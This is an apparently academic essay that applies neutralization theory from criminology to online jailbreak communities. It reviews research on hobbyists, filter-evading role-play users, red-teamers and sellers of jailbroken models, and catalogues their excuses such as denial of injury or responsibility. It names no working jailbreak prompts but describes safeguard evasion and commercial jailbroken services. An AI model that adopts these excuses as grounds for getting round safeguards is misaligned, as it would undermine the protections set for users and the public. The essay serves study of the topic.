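# Why Jailbreak Communities See Evasion as Righteous: An Account from Neutralization Theory

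## Who trades jailbreaks, and which rules do they break?

In AI, a jailbreak is an input written to make a language model give an answer that its safeguards are meant to block. A language model is an AI system that is trained on text and answers written requests; chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. Safeguards are the measures a company uses to stop its model from giving certain answers. They include training the model to decline some requests, filters that scan inputs and outputs, and rules that let the company close an account. A model's response is a refusal if it declines the request, and an over-refusal if that request was harmless or legitimate.

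People began trading jailbreaks almost as soon as OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Jailbreak communities formed, mostly online, where members share, improve and discuss them. Many members do not think of themselves as wrongdoers, and describe what they do as harmless, as something the companies deserve, or as a public service. Neutralization theory, which criminologists have had since 1957, seeks to explain how people justify breaking rules that they largely accept. Nobody appears to have tested it on jailbreakers. Applying it to them requires knowing who offers these justifications and which rule they have broken, and both are harder to establish than they seem.

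### Where jailbreaks circulate

Screenshots of jailbreaks first spread on Twitter (now X) and Reddit, according to *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023). The largest known gathering place was r/ChatGPTJailbreak, a user-run Reddit forum. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that it had about 13,500 accounts in 2023, and *Dark LLMs* (2025) gives roughly 141,000 for spring 2025. According to the technology news site PiunikaWeb (2025), the forum had more than 229,000 when Reddit closed it that December, about seventeen times the 2023 figure.

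Joining such a forum takes one click, however, and most members seem only to have read it. Shen and colleagues found just 183 accounts that had posted a jailbreak there in a form the researchers could extract, a little over one per cent of the forum's membership at the time. Meanwhile, *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) found that posts about jailbreaks on r/ChatGPT, the general forum for the product, fell from 3.8% of the total in March 2023 to 0.4% late in the period. This decline could reflect enthusiasts moving to a dedicated forum or ordinary users losing interest.

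Shen and colleagues collected 1,405 jailbreaks from 14 sources between December 2022 and December 2023. The jailbreaks tended to appear first on Reddit or Discord, a chat service divided into servers that people join by invitation, and to reach prompt-sharing websites such as FlowGPT about three weeks later. The 131 "jailbreak communities" they report are clusters of prompts that an algorithm grouped by similar wording, not groups of people, as some readers have assumed. Most of the clusters had only a couple of contributors.

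Of the 803 accounts that shared a jailbreak, 632 did so only once. Only 28 kept sharing them for more than a hundred days, averaging nine each. If there is a subculture here, in the sociological sense of a group with its own norms, language and ways of earning status, most of the accounts were probably part of it only briefly.

Some of the trade is also hidden from public view. *PrompTrend* (2025) found that 42.9% of the jailbreaks it collected first appeared on Discord, much of which outsiders cannot search. Shen and colleagues found Discord users who asked others not to post their prompts on public sites because they feared detection, and one family of prompts took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit. Research on jailbreakers therefore tends to over-represent those who are willing to post publicly.

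Many more people outside these communities get past a refusal now and then and would not call it anything. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) reports a survey from the summer of 2024 that screened 3,270 British adults and questioned 906 who used a chatbot at least weekly. About 28% of those who answered had tried to obtain something the chatbot had refused to give. The proportion is higher among people who remembered being refused, since 351 respondents recalled a refusal and 231 had tried to get round one. Grosse and Ebert count any such attempt as jailbreaking, with or without a borrowed prompt, but they wonder whether "exploring a new technology" would be a better name for most of it. Their figure is best read as a measure of how common it is to disregard a refusal, and it cannot show how many people belong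 to a jailbreak community.

### Hobbyists

The research describes four kinds of participant: hobbyists, users who want a particular sort of blocked content, testers who look for weaknesses so that someone can repair them, and sellers who supply criminals. People can move between these groups. One hobbyist whom Inie and colleagues interviewed gave as a motive, "I want somebody to hire me to do this", and being hired would have made that person a tester. The distinction still matters because almost everything known about why people jailbreak comes from hobbyists, and it is easy to apply it to the other groups without evidence.

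Inie and colleagues held 28 video interviews in December 2022 and January 2023, averaging just under an hour each, and published the final version of their paper, *Summon a demon and bind it*, in *PLOS ONE* in 2025. They used grounded theory, in which researchers begin without a hypothesis, tag passages in the interviews, group the tags into categories, and stop recruiting once new interviews no longer change the categories. They wrote to the people most active in open online discussion of jailbreaks, then asked each interviewee to suggest others. The interviewees included research scientists, a penetration tester (someone who breaks into computer systems with the owner's permission), a game designer, an artist and a person who did inventory at a weed farm. The great majority were men. Of the twelve practitioners approached who were not men, four agreed to talk.

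Most of the 28 interviewees (more than 14, as the study defines "most") did it for fun, which was hard to separate from curiosity. One participant described drifting into an hour or two of trial and error without having meant to start. Some played games with a set target, such as getting the model to explain how to raise the dead. Many (between 7 and 13) also said they feared harm if companies and the public kept trusting systems that a clever opponent could break. Work and attention were also motives. A few interviewees already had jobs on professional testing teams or in related research, and many mentioned the credit that a good find earned them online. One had posted a comic exchange that about 100,000 people saw.

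It is unclear how far these findings generalize. The participants chose to post in public and to talk to researchers, and they were describing their own motives, for which fun and concern for others are agreeable things to report. Only two of them called the activity jailbreaking. Inie and colleagues called it "red teaming" and made absence of malice part of the definition. They acknowledge that participants were unlikely to confess a crime to them, and that people who attack models in secret fall outside what they set out to describe. Their description of the activity as non-malicious therefore reflects, to a considerable extent, a decision about whom to include, and is not a finding about jailbreakers in general.

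The interviews also took place within about two months of ChatGPT's release, before GPT-4 existed, when one participant described the whole scene as "maybe at most like a dozen people on Twitter". It is unclear whether the quarter of a million people who later subscribed to a forum resemble these founders. Early jailbreaks mostly produced text that was rude, silly or embarrassing to a company, whereas Mascellino (2026), in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*, reports on a commercial tool for attacking computer systems that runs on jailbroken models. A hobbyist who considered the pastime innocent in January 2023 may well have been right at the time.

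The survey by Grosse and Ebert partly checks the interview findings against a broader population. Respondents mentioned entertainment (121), testing the limits (129) and wanting specific information (120) about equally often, and many gave more than one reason. This supports the picture of curiosity and play, and adds a practical motive that was rare among the interviewed enthusiasts. But the survey listed only these three reasons, with a free-text box for anything else. It had no option for concern about public safety or resentment of the company, so it leaves open how many people jailbreak believing that they are in the right.

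### Users who want what the filter blocks

A second large group wants a story, usually a romantic or sexual one, and tries to get past the filter because it interferes, not out of interest in the model's limits. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,078 Reddit posts by users of Character.AI, a service where people create and share chatbot characters. Some users complained that characters turned sexual uninvited, but far more complained about the filter, which could stop a reply halfway through, often at the high point of a scene. Users widely believed that tighter filtering had made the characters duller and more forgetful. Some asked the forum how to get round the filter, while others showed off what they had managed and were admired for it.

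Instead of jailbreaking, these users can switch to another service. *Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about romance with AI, found similar complaints about filters, often alongside tips for services with looser moderation. People who can leave have less need to defend staying and breaking the rules, but the posts don't show whether those who stay justify themselves more. They record what users wrote to one another when they were annoyed, and no researcher asked those users what they thought of the rule. Kieserman and colleagues presume that the company tightened its filters because so many of its users were minors, and some of the posts they read mention skipped classes and homework. Some of the users asking how to get past the filter may therefore have been the minors it was meant to protect.

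### Testers

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses so that someone can repair them. AI companies employ staff and hire outside firms to do this, and they also benefit from volunteers who report what they find. The newest interviews are with this group. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) draws on 22 interviews with AI practitioners who develop red-teaming methods and datasets. *Organization Matters* (2025) draws on 17 interviews with people in or close to the work in China, including company staff, outsourced testers and university researchers.

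Both studies cover how testers categorize harms, what they test, and how their organizations shape the job. They are of limited use for explaining why evasion might feel righteous, since someone who attacks a model at the owner's request has nothing to excuse. Volunteers are harder to classify, because an unpaid tester who publishes a jailbreak as a warning does outwardly the same thing as a hobbyist who publishes one for applause. They differ in their intentions, which readers of the post cannot check. The term "red teaming" is likewise used loosely. PiunikaWeb applied it, in quotation marks, to the community around the forum that Reddit closed.

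### Sellers

The sellers attract the most press. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the security company Sophos found a service named Luciferus that was sold by subscription and could generate malware. *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (Todd, August 2026) describes another service, Kriminal.ai, which was advertised to cybercriminals on the open web, with five price tiers and payment in cryptocurrency. According to the security researchers who examined it, Kriminal.ai was reselling jailbroken access to Grok, the chatbot built into X.

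Counts of the underground trade suggest that it is modest. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) began with 16,106 listings from three underground forums and, after filtering and manual checks, identified 32 that involved uncensored models. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) collected 97,895 discussion threads from cybercrime forums, dated between November 2022 and December 2025, and read more than 3,000 closely. They found plenty of interest in AI but little disruption to how cybercrime works. Most AI adopters used ordinary commercial products, and the researchers thought the idea of the jailbroken model as a hacking instructor was overstated. Their main sample ends before the services just described came to light, so the trade may have grown since. Even so, there is no good reason to think the typical jailbreaker supplies organized crime.

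Research on sellers mostly describes their products, prices and customers. Their beliefs about what they do remain largely unstudied, and profit needs less explaining than the other motives. The justifications that make jailbreaking puzzling come mainly from hobbyists, volunteer testers and frustrated users, and of these groups only hobbyists have been at all well represented in interviews.

### Which rule?

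Jailbreakers can break several kinds of rules. Criminal law forbids certain acts whatever tool a person uses. A company's terms of use bind the customer by contract. Platforms such as Reddit and Discord set conditions for what their members may post. A model's refusal is a rule only in a loose sense, because it is a product of training and filters and may not match the company's written rules. These differences matter because neutralization theory concerns people who accept the rule they are breaking. Someone can fully respect the criminal law but give a refusal no more moral weight than an error message, and that person would have no guilt to explain away after bypassing it.

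Two respondents to Grosse and Ebert's survey explained why they pressed on after a refusal. One was writing a book with a gory scene. The other thought the chatbot had misread the request, and added, "I was doing nothing wrong". Both overrode a refusal without committing any evident crime, and there is no sign that either posted anything a forum might forbid. Whether they breached a contract depends on the terms of use, which may prohibit any circumvention of safeguards or only certain uses. Authorized testers are a clearer example, since they routinely defeat refusals without breaking any rules.

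A company's terms can forbid things that the law allows. The OpenAI usage policy that Shen and colleagues worked from in 2023 prohibited malware and fraud, but also pornography, legal opinions, financial advice and political lobbying. An adult who used a jailbreak to get an erotic story or a legal opinion on a dispute with a landlord broke OpenAI's rules but, in most countries, no law. Even without a jailbreak, the version of ChatGPT that Shen and colleagues tested answered around 41% of their questions from the forbidden categories. A user could therefore violate the policy without meeting a refusal, and might reasonably have concluded that the request was allowed.

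Platform rules concern sharing jailbreaks more than using them. A forum's ban on jailbreak posts covers someone who posts one without ever having run it on a model, but not someone who only uses one in private. Reddit closed r/ChatGPTJailbreak under its Rule 8, according to the RoboRhythms blog post *r/ChatGPTJailbreak Banned After Rule 8 Enforcement*. The post, which is not a strong source, treats the closure as a matter of company policy rather than law. Platform rules and chatbot rules are less separate on X because X has its own chatbot, and PiunikaWeb reported that X was changing its rules at about the same time to make jailbreaking punishable.

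Criminal law applies mainly to what people do with a chatbot's answers. In most countries, a customer who uses a tool like the one in Mascellino's report to attack somebody else's network without permission commits a crime, and it would be the same crime if the tool contained no AI. It is less clear whether bypassing a chatbot's safeguards could by itself count as unauthorized access to a computer, and the answer may vary by country. AI-assisted crime also doesn't require a jailbreak. Anyone can download and alter the files of an open-weight model, so a user with some skill can remove its safeguards altogether. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found forum members giving each other instructions for building tools on uncensored models that run on their own machines.

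## What does neutralization theory claim, and how well is it supported?

Neutralization theory began as an argument about juvenile delinquents. By the 1950s most American criminologists agreed that young people learned crime from one another, but few had looked closely at what they learned. In *Delinquent Boys* (1955), the sociologist Albert Cohen argued that working-class boys who could not win respect by middle-class standards formed a subculture that admired whatever respectable people condemned. Sykes and Matza disagreed in *Techniques of Neutralization* (1957). They argued that most delinquents share the values of the society around them, but pick up reasons from their friends for thinking a rule does not bind them on a particular occasion.

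If Cohen is right, members of a jailbreak forum admire evasion because outsiders condemn it. Neutralization theory instead implies that most members would agree that a chatbot should not help a poisoner, and would explain why their own requests are different.

### Why delinquents seem to respect the law

Sykes and Matza began with the observation that many delinquents appeared to feel guilt or shame. A boy who thought theft was right would instead feel wronged when the police caught him, as conscientious objectors did in wartime. They advised caution about the evidence for this shame, which came largely from clinicians and people who worked with young offenders. They also noticed that delinquents tended to admire honest people. A boy might be devoted to a pious mother or a forgiving priest, and furious if somebody accused a sporting hero of breaking the law.

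Delinquents were also selective about their victims. They had unwritten rules against stealing from friends or vandalizing a church of their own faith, and one Jewish gang left Jewish drunks alone when it robbed others. If they saw theft as a virtue, they would have little reason to spare anyone. Children also depend on adults, and nearly all adults, including many who break the law themselves, condemn delinquency. Adults who train children to steal, as Fagin does in *Oliver Twist*, are probably rare. Children who grow up with this disapproval can't simply ignore it, though they can find an answer to it.

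These observations are evidence against the idea that delinquents completely invert society's values. They are weaker evidence that a delinquent feels bound by the particular rule he breaks. Shame may be embarrassment at getting caught, and a thief who spares his friends may only want to keep their friendship. Sykes and Matza took a related distinction from Max Weber, that a thief may recognize the law as legitimate without accepting that it is morally right. They believed that delinquents often accept the law as both legitimate and morally right, but the four observations don't establish this for any particular rule. This matters for jailbreaking because the rule in question may be only a company's terms of use.

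If delinquents believe in the rules, neutralization theory has to explain why they break them. Sykes and Matza start from the fact that hardly any rule holds without exception. People who think killing is wrong make an exception for enemy soldiers in battle, but not once those soldiers are captured. Criminal law also has exceptions, since a defendant can plead self-defence, necessity, insanity or being too young to be responsible. Delinquents make similar pleas but stretch them further than a court, or most other people, would accept. Sykes and Matza called this "an unrecognized extension of defenses to crimes".

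### The five techniques

They sorted the pleas into five types. Film piracy can illustrate all of them, because many people who would never steal a DVD from a shop will download a film from an unlicensed website. Suppose a student downloads a new film this way.

She might begin with a denial of responsibility, the claim that the act was not really her own doing. Sykes and Matza included more than accidents under this heading. Delinquents may also blame unloving parents, bad company or a poor neighbourhood, and come to see themselves as billiard balls moved by outside forces. The student could say that a friend sent her a link and the film started to play, or that anyone living on a student's income would end up on such sites. Neither remark disputes that piracy is wrong. Sykes and Matza noted that this reasoning resembles sociologists' own explanations of crime, but they were interested in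 how it deflected blame rather than whether it was true.

Denial of injury is the claim that the act hurt nobody. Vandals may call the damage mischief because the owner can afford the repairs, and car thieves may say they were borrowing the car. Gang members may treat a fight as a private quarrel between willing parties. The law draws a similar line between acts that are wrong in themselves and acts that are wrong only because a statute forbids them. Our student could say the studio lost nothing because she would never have bought a ticket, or that it lost a few dollars and will not notice. The claim about the ticket may well be true and still be a neutralization, because a neutralization only has to let someone set aside a rule she would otherwise follow. This makes the term awkward to use as a criticism.

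Denial of the victim has two senses. In one, a person admits the harm but insists that the injured party deserved it, casting the act as a punishment and the offender as an avenger. Sykes and Matza's examples were vandalism against an unfair teacher, theft from a crooked shopkeeper, and assaults on gay men and on members of minorities who had supposedly got "out of place". These examples show that offenders can feel justified whether or not the target did anything wrong. The student would use this version if she said that the studio deserves the harm because it cheats its writers and overcharges its audiences.

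In the other sense, a person accuses nobody because no victim comes to mind. Victims are easy to forget when they are absent, unknown or abstract, as is common in property crime, and it may then never occur to the person that the rule applies. The student, alone with a file from an anonymous server, may think about the film but never about the people who made it. This is closer to a lapse of attention than to a justification. It is also hard to study, because someone who never thought about a victim cannot report having dismissed one.

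In condemnation of the condemners, the offender turns from the act to the faults of those who disapprove of it, for example by saying that the police are corrupt, teachers have favourites, and success is a matter of luck or connections. The student might answer a lecture on copyright by saying that the executives behind it avoid their taxes. When the critic is also the injured party, as a film studio is, the same grievance can support two claims. She denies the victim if she concludes that the studio deserves to lose money, and condemns the condemner if she concludes that it has no right to lecture her. AI companies are in the studio's position, since they write the rules, complain when people break them and may suffer some of the harm.

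The last technique is the appeal to higher loyalties, the claim that a more pressing duty required breaking the rule. Sykes and Matza had in mind duties to small groups such as siblings, friends or a gang. A boy who refuses to inform on a friend may face a dilemma because he believes in both the law and his duty to the friend, even though he puts the friend first. The student might have promised a film to a housebound grandmother. People can make the same kind of argument for a much larger cause, such as public safety or free access to information, although the original account doesn't cover causes on that scale.

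### Before the act

Sykes and Matza agreed that offenders use justifications after an act to deal with blame, but claimed that a justification can also precede the act and make it possible. On this account, the offender already has a motive, such as wanting to see the film, but is held back by the guilt she expects to feel and the disapproval she expects from people whose opinion matters to her. A justification that fits the case deals with both in advance and leaves her free to act "without serious damage to" her self-image. She still believes in the rule and may apply it to other people the same evening.

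The idea draws partly on earlier work by the criminologist Donald Cressey, who found that embezzlers told themselves they had only borrowed the money (Kaptein and van Helvoort, 2018, *A Model of Neutralization Techniques*). A cashier who thinks of the money as a loan can take it and still think of herself as honest, but she might not take it if she had to call it theft.

Matza later called the resulting state drift. Dickinson and Jacques (2019), in *Drug Sellers' Neutralizations of Guiltless Drug Sales*, quote a description of it as "episodic relief from moral constraint". A person in drift can commit a crime but need not, and may return to ordinary behaviour without deciding to. In this theory, neutralization therefore permits an act but does not compel it. Many people may accept an excuse for piracy but never pirate a film, because they do not want to or do not know how.

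This modesty makes the theory more plausible but also harder to refute. "Techniques of Neutralization" (1957) also concedes that justifications often fail, which is why delinquents still feel guilty, and that some offenders are so cut off from conventional society that they need no justification. A sceptic could complain that the theory is compatible with guilt, partial guilt and no guilt at all. Researchers can still test it, however. If justifications cause rule-breaking, people should hold them before they break the rule, and the justifications should matter most to people who think the act is wrong, since nobody else has a scruple to overcome.

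### Longer lists of excuses

Sykes and Matza asked for research on which groups use which techniques, and on which techniques suit which offences. Much of the later work added more techniques instead. Dickinson and Jacques list several of them with their originators. The defence of necessity, which W. William Minor described in 1981, is the plea that there was little other choice. The student could say that no legal service in her country offers the film. In the metaphor of the ledger, from a 1974 study by Carl Klockars, good conduct builds up credit that covers an occasional lapse, so she could say that she already pays for three subscriptions. The claim of normality is that everyone does it, and she could say that her whole class watches films this way. Postponement means putting off any thought about guilt, so she could press play and worry about it another day.

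Some of these fit the original idea badly. Postponement gives no reason why the rule should not apply. "Everyone does it" may be a plea for leniency, but it may also be an accurate report that people no longer treat the rule as binding, in which case there is nothing to neutralize. Dickinson and Jacques cite the view that the number of types has no theoretical limit, because the excuses available to people depend on their culture and situation. That is probably correct, but if the list is long enough, anyone searching a forum for neutralizations will find that almost any remark about a broken rule matches something on it.

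To organize the lists, Kaptein and van Helvoort collected 1,251 different neutralizations from academic and professional writing. They sorted them into four groups, according to whether people distort the facts, negate the norm, blame the circumstances or hide behind themselves. In the film example, the student could say that nobody lost any money, that copyright should not cover films that nobody sells in her country, that the legal site was down, or that she has no self-control.

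The groups are ordered by how much each excuse concedes. If a friend shows the student that the studio did lose money, she can still object to copyright. If she pleads weak self-control, she has already conceded the facts and the rule, and has little left to argue. Each group contains three techniques with five variants apiece, for a total of 60 variants. Nine academics and practitioners who sorted 30 sample excuses chose the same variant as the researchers 85% of the time, so other people appear able to use the categories. But Kaptein and van Helvoort, like many recent researchers, don't distinguish justifications made before the act from those made after it. This is sensible in a classification, but it doesn't test the theory's claim that justifications help cause the act.

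Psychologists study much the same behaviour under the name of moral disengagement, Albert Bandura's concept of how people do harm without the self-reproach that their moral standards would normally bring. They may shift responsibility onto others, ignore the consequences or blame the victim, all of which correspond closely to the 1957 techniques. They may also use euphemisms, compare the act with something worse, or regard the victim as less than human. Ljubičić, Ignjatović and Ilić (2018), in *Who Assuages Feelings of Guilt?*, consider the two theories virtually identical and criticize Bandura for never mentioning the earlier one. They have a point, but the theories differ somewhat in scope. Moral disengagement concerns harm and a person's own conscience, whereas neutralization concerns rule-breaking and includes other people's disapproval as well as guilt. Neutralization may therefore apply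 to a user who breaks a chatbot company's terms to write a harmless story, but moral disengagement does not, because the story does no harm.

### Do the excuses come first?

Ljubičić and colleagues describe the correlations between excuses and offending in earlier research as positive but generally weak. These correlations don't establish which comes first, and in 1969 the criminologist Travis Hirschi suggested that the theory might have the order wrong. In his view, people with weak ties to family, school and conventional beliefs are already free to break rules and don't need to talk themselves into it. Their excuses may come after the offence. Excuses would still matter in that case, as Dickinson and Jacques recount, because an excuse adopted after one offence can make the next one easier.

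A survey that questions people only once cannot show whether excuses cause the behavior they excuse. Such a survey might find that students who accept excuses for piracy download twice as many films as students who reject them, but three explanations would fit that result equally well. The excuses may have led to the downloads, or the students may have started downloading first and then adopted opinions to match. Friends who pirate films may also have supplied both the opinions and the links, with neither causing the other.

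Panel studies provide better evidence because they question the same people at least twice. Researchers can compare people who had offended equally often at the start and see whether those who accepted more excuses went on to offend more. They can also test whether people who offended more came to accept more excuses. But the rounds of a panel are often a year apart, whereas a neutralization is supposed to take effect in the moments before an act. The surveys measure a general willingness to accept excuses and cannot show what anyone was thinking just before offending.

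In an early panel study, *Techniques of Neutralization*, Minor (1981) questioned 478 students twice about petty misconduct, including marijuana use, fighting and drunken disorder. Minor had proposed that excuses should matter most to people who are mostly conformist and only beginning to deviate, since they have the most scruples to overcome. Students who accepted more excuses tended to misbehave more afterwards, but the link was stronger among those who had already committed the misconduct in question than among those who had not. This was the reverse of what Minor expected, but it would make sense if excuses mainly help people to continue.

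The most favourable evidence comes from the criminologist Robert Agnew, whose 1994 study of violence among American adolescents followed more than 1,600 of them from one year to the next. Few approved of violence in general, but a large share accepted justifications for it in some situations, mostly by denying the victim. The theory assumes this combination of a general rule and generous exceptions. Accepting the justifications also contributed to later violence, as Ljubičić and colleagues note, and the effect was greatest among adolescents who disapproved of violence and had delinquent friends. The result for those who disapproved is hard to explain if excuses play no part in causing violence, because the link should then have been at least as strong among people with no objection to violence.

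In 2005 the criminologists Shadd Maruna and Heith Copes reviewed about five decades of research and judged the support for the theory mixed. They thought part of the problem was treating it as an explanation of how people start offending, and they doubted that anyone could neutralize an act before committing it. They thought it better explained why people persist or stop. Their doubt seems too strong if they meant it literally, since a person can find a reason to do something before doing it for the first time. But it was a fair reading of the evidence. In 2019 Dickinson and Jacques still found only limited support for the claim that excuses precede a first offence, and named Agnew's study as the exception.

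Copes has since helped to produce some of the better evidence for the causal claim. Morris and Copes (2012), in *Exploring the Temporal Dynamics of the Neutralization/Delinquency Relationship*, used data from the Denver Youth Survey and matched the excuses to particular kinds of delinquency. They found that accepting excuses predicted delinquency better than delinquency predicted accepting excuses, although the effects varied with the kind of offence. Topalli, Higgins and Copes (2014), in *A causal model of neutralization acceptance and delinquency*, followed juveniles from age 12 to 16 and also concluded that neutralization contributed to delinquency. They found four groups whose acceptance of excuses followed parallel paths over those years, and the groups with higher acceptance were more delinquent. This is hard to reconcile with drift, because it suggests that for some adolescents relief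 from moral constraint is closer to a lasting trait than to an episode.

Rebellon, Manasse and colleagues (2014), in *Rationalizing Delinquency*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from a panel of 626 young people in New Hampshire. Attitudes and behaviour influenced each other, but the effect of behaviour on attitudes was much stronger. The studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. The Denver study asked about excuses for specific offences, whereas an attitude toward delinquency can include simple approval, and someone who approves of an act doesn't need an excuse for it. The young people in the two samples may also have differed, and nobody has yet shown which explanation is right.

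Together, the panel studies make it likely that excuses and offending reinforce each other, and they support the theory better as an account of why people continue than of why they begin. If the same holds for jailbreaking, many people may get past their first refusal out of curiosity and justify jailbreaking only after it becomes a habit. Someone who starts without meaning to, as one hobbyist interviewed by Inie and colleagues did, is unlikely to have justified it beforehand. No panel study has followed jailbreakers, so this remains a guess based on studies of fighting and marijuana use among teenagers.

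### Breaking rules at a keyboard

Research on piracy and on workplace computer rules is closer to jailbreaking because the rules are often contractual or technical, rule-breakers don't see the injured party, and they include many respectable adults. Morris and Higgins (2009), in *Neutralizing Potential and Self-Reported Digital Piracy*, surveyed 585 American undergraduates about illegal downloads of music, software and films. They asked what the students had already done and, using short invented scenarios, what they would be willing to do.

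Students who accepted more excuses reported more piracy of every kind, and the relationship was clearer for music and films than for software. In the scenarios, neutralization predicted willingness to download a music CD but, according to a summary of the study's findings, not a film. The result for music held even when the researchers took past piracy into account, which makes it harder to dismiss the excuses as a by-product of what students had already done. Still, Morris and Higgins describe the support for neutralization as modest, and they thought friends' behaviour might be the most important factor. They also note earlier research in which many people regarded some forms of piracy as normal, so those people may have had nothing to neutralize.

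Some excuses seem to matter more than others. Siponen, Vance and Willison (2012), in *New insights into the problem of software piracy*, surveyed 183 graduate students at a European business school. Appealing to higher loyalties and condemning the condemners both strongly predicted an intention to pirate software. Shame and moral beliefs were also strong predictors. Siponen and colleagues recommended that anti-piracy campaigns address the two excuses instead of relying on formal penalties.

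Perceptions of harm may also matter. *Digital piracy through the lens of moral intensity and risk perception* (2026) reports that, in surveys of 625 adults in the United States and 514 in Slovenia, those who saw piracy as more damaging to society were less likely to pirate and less likely to rationalize it. This pattern would fit pirates denying an injury they could otherwise see, but it would also fit pirates sincerely believing there was no injury. A questionnaire that records only perceived harm cannot distinguish between the two.

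Some of the most detailed figures concern employees who break computer security rules. Siponen and Vance (2010), in *Neutralization*, described a character who breaks a company's rules, for instance by copying customer records to an unencrypted USB drive before a business trip. They asked respondents how likely they would be to do the same and how far they agreed with various excuses. The correlations between agreeing with each excuse and intending to break the rules appear below, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

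| Technique | An example of what respondents rated | Correlation with intention |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to higher loyalties | Breaking the policy is all right to get a job done | 0.66 |
| Defence of necessity | Breaking it is all right in a hurry | 0.57 |
| Metaphor of the ledger | Hard work makes up for an occasional violation | 0.55 |
| Denial of injury | Breaking it is OK if nobody gets hurt | 0.53 |
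| Condemnation of the condemners | Breaking an unreasonable policy is not as wrong | 0.45 |
| Denial of responsibility | Breaking it is OK if you don't understand it | 0.34 |

By comparison, expecting formal punishment correlated with intention at −0.28, and expecting to lose the respect of colleagues and managers correlated at −0.30. Siponen and Vance think organizations should consider neutralization when they write and enforce security policies, and the figures reasonably support this view.

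The correlations probably overstate the support for the theory, though. Agreeing that it is all right to break the policy in a hurry is close to saying that you intend to break it, and respondents answered both questions in the same questionnaire. The techniques were also hard to tell apart, with a correlation of 0.77 between higher loyalties and necessity. Some of the statements differ greatly from their 1957 originals. Getting a job done is a weak example of a higher loyalty, and calling a policy unreasonable criticizes the rule, not the people who enforce it. An employee could hold that opinion after careful thought, with no guilt to relieve. The list also omits denial of the victim, which limits what the results can show about why rule-breaking might feel righteous.

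Excuses seem to influence people even when the threatened punishment is severe. Trinkle, Warkentin and colleagues (2021), in *High-Risk Deviant Decisions*, gave future auditors a scenario about altering working papers to hide a security problem, an offence that could end their careers. The prospect of punishment reduced their intention to do it, but denial of responsibility, such as the argument that a supervisor had applied pressure, still played a part. *The Nexus Between Sanctions and Neutralization in Information Security* (2025) found in a survey of 246 British employees that neutralization weakened the effect of sanctions, though strict sanctions could offset this. A chatbot company has fewer threats available than an employer or a professional body, since it can close an account but the user can often open another.

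In the broadest of the workplace studies, *Effects of Sanctions, Moral Beliefs, and Neutralization on Information Security Policy Violations*, Vance, Siponen and Straub (2020) surveyed 615 employees of one multinational company in 48 countries. Each employee read one of six scenarios, such as sharing a password or reading confidential documents, and rated how likely they were to do the same. Some versions included a statement that the character knew the act was a violation, but this made no significant difference to the ratings. About 12% of the employees who may have seen the invitation took part, and the study measured intentions rather than conduct.

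Adding neutralization to a model that already included sanctions raised the share of variation in intentions it explained from 13% to about 22%. In the full model, neutralization had a coefficient of 0.20, so with the other factors equal, an increase of one standard deviation in accepting excuses went with an increase of a fifth of a standard deviation in the intention to break the rule. Neither formal punishment nor the disapproval of others had a significant effect, and shame had a small one, at −0.12. Moral belief, meaning whether employees thought the act was wrong in the first place, had the largest effect, at −0.47, more than twice the size of the effect for neutralization.

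## Why do jailbreakers say that nobody is hurt, and when is that true?

Jailbreakers come up with their own excuses, whereas employees in surveys of workplace rule-breaking rate excuses that researchers wrote. Jailbreakers deny injury when they say that a chatbot's answer is only text on a private screen, or that the information is already public. They deny responsibility when they say that the model wrote the answer, or that the company should have built a better model. Others may offer no excuse because they never think of the person they could hurt, which Sykes and Matza counted as a form of denial of the victim.

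Whether a denial of injury is accurate depends on what the jailbreak produced and whom it affected.

### What jailbreakers say

The plainest denial of injury in Inie and colleagues' interviews comes from a participant called P13, who said that if a private chatbot produces something rude and "you're the only person who sees it, who cares, right?" P13 thought attacks became a problem once they affected other people, as when users tricked chatbots on social media into insulting strangers. P13 called this trolling people indirectly through a bot, and said it was bad. Most people would probably accept P13's exception for private use, but not the excuses given by Sykes and Matza's delinquents.

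P10 made the broader claim that it does not matter if an AI produces racist text, since "People are either going to be racist or not racist. That's their problem." P10 denies injury by assuming that the text changes nobody's mind, and leaves responsibility with the reader. That assumption is doubtful. P10 also overlooks the people the text is about, whom it can hurt even if it persuades nobody.

P10 did worry about harm, though, and feared that the head of OpenAI might kill everyone by building ever more powerful AI while wrongly believing he had it under control. Racist text looks minor beside that. P18 thought inoffensive output mattered commercially, for instance in customer support, but doubted that it had much deeper importance. Both may have been excusing the output by comparing it with something worse, as in Bandura's account, or they may have ranked the harms correctly.

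Denials of responsibility stand out less in these interviews. The closest example is P13's story about a website that wrote and illustrated children's stories on request. P13 explained to someone else how to attack it, and after the attack the site began showing pictures of people being beheaded. P13 said, truthfully, "I didn't attack it myself," and described the episode as a real harm. But the attack followed P13's explanation, and anyone who posts a jailbreak is in much the same position.

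The model does write the text, but this does little to excuse a person who worked hard to get it. Inie and colleagues remark that someone who spends twenty turns goading a model into toxic output will probably not be too shocked by it. They were explaining why such output does little harm to the person who sought it, but that person's effort also makes the output hard to disown. The excuse is much better for someone who made an ordinary request. Nobody would blame P04, who was testing a model meant to act as a counsellor, described some unremarkable problems, and got a reply recommending suicide.

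Blaming the company has a similar limit, because the company and the user can both be at fault for the same output. If a pharmacist leaves a cabinet unlocked and a customer empties it, the pharmacist was careless, but the customer still stole the pills. The criticism of the company may be fair, but it defends the user only if they did not expect what the model produced.

### A story that only its author reads

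The denial of injury is accurate when, for example, an adult uses a jailbreak to write a violent, racist story, reads it once and deletes it. The characters are invented, and nobody else will come across the story. The user may have broken the company's terms, but the company has lost little beyond some computing time. A critic could still object, perhaps rightly, that enjoying such a story is distasteful or bad for the user's character, but that objection does not identify a victim.

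The story might harm only its author. Some safeguards protect users from what a model may tell them, and P04's experience shows why a company might want them. An adult can reasonably decide to do without that protection, but a child's decision carries less weight. Members of an anonymous forum cannot tell whether someone who says no harm was done is an adult.

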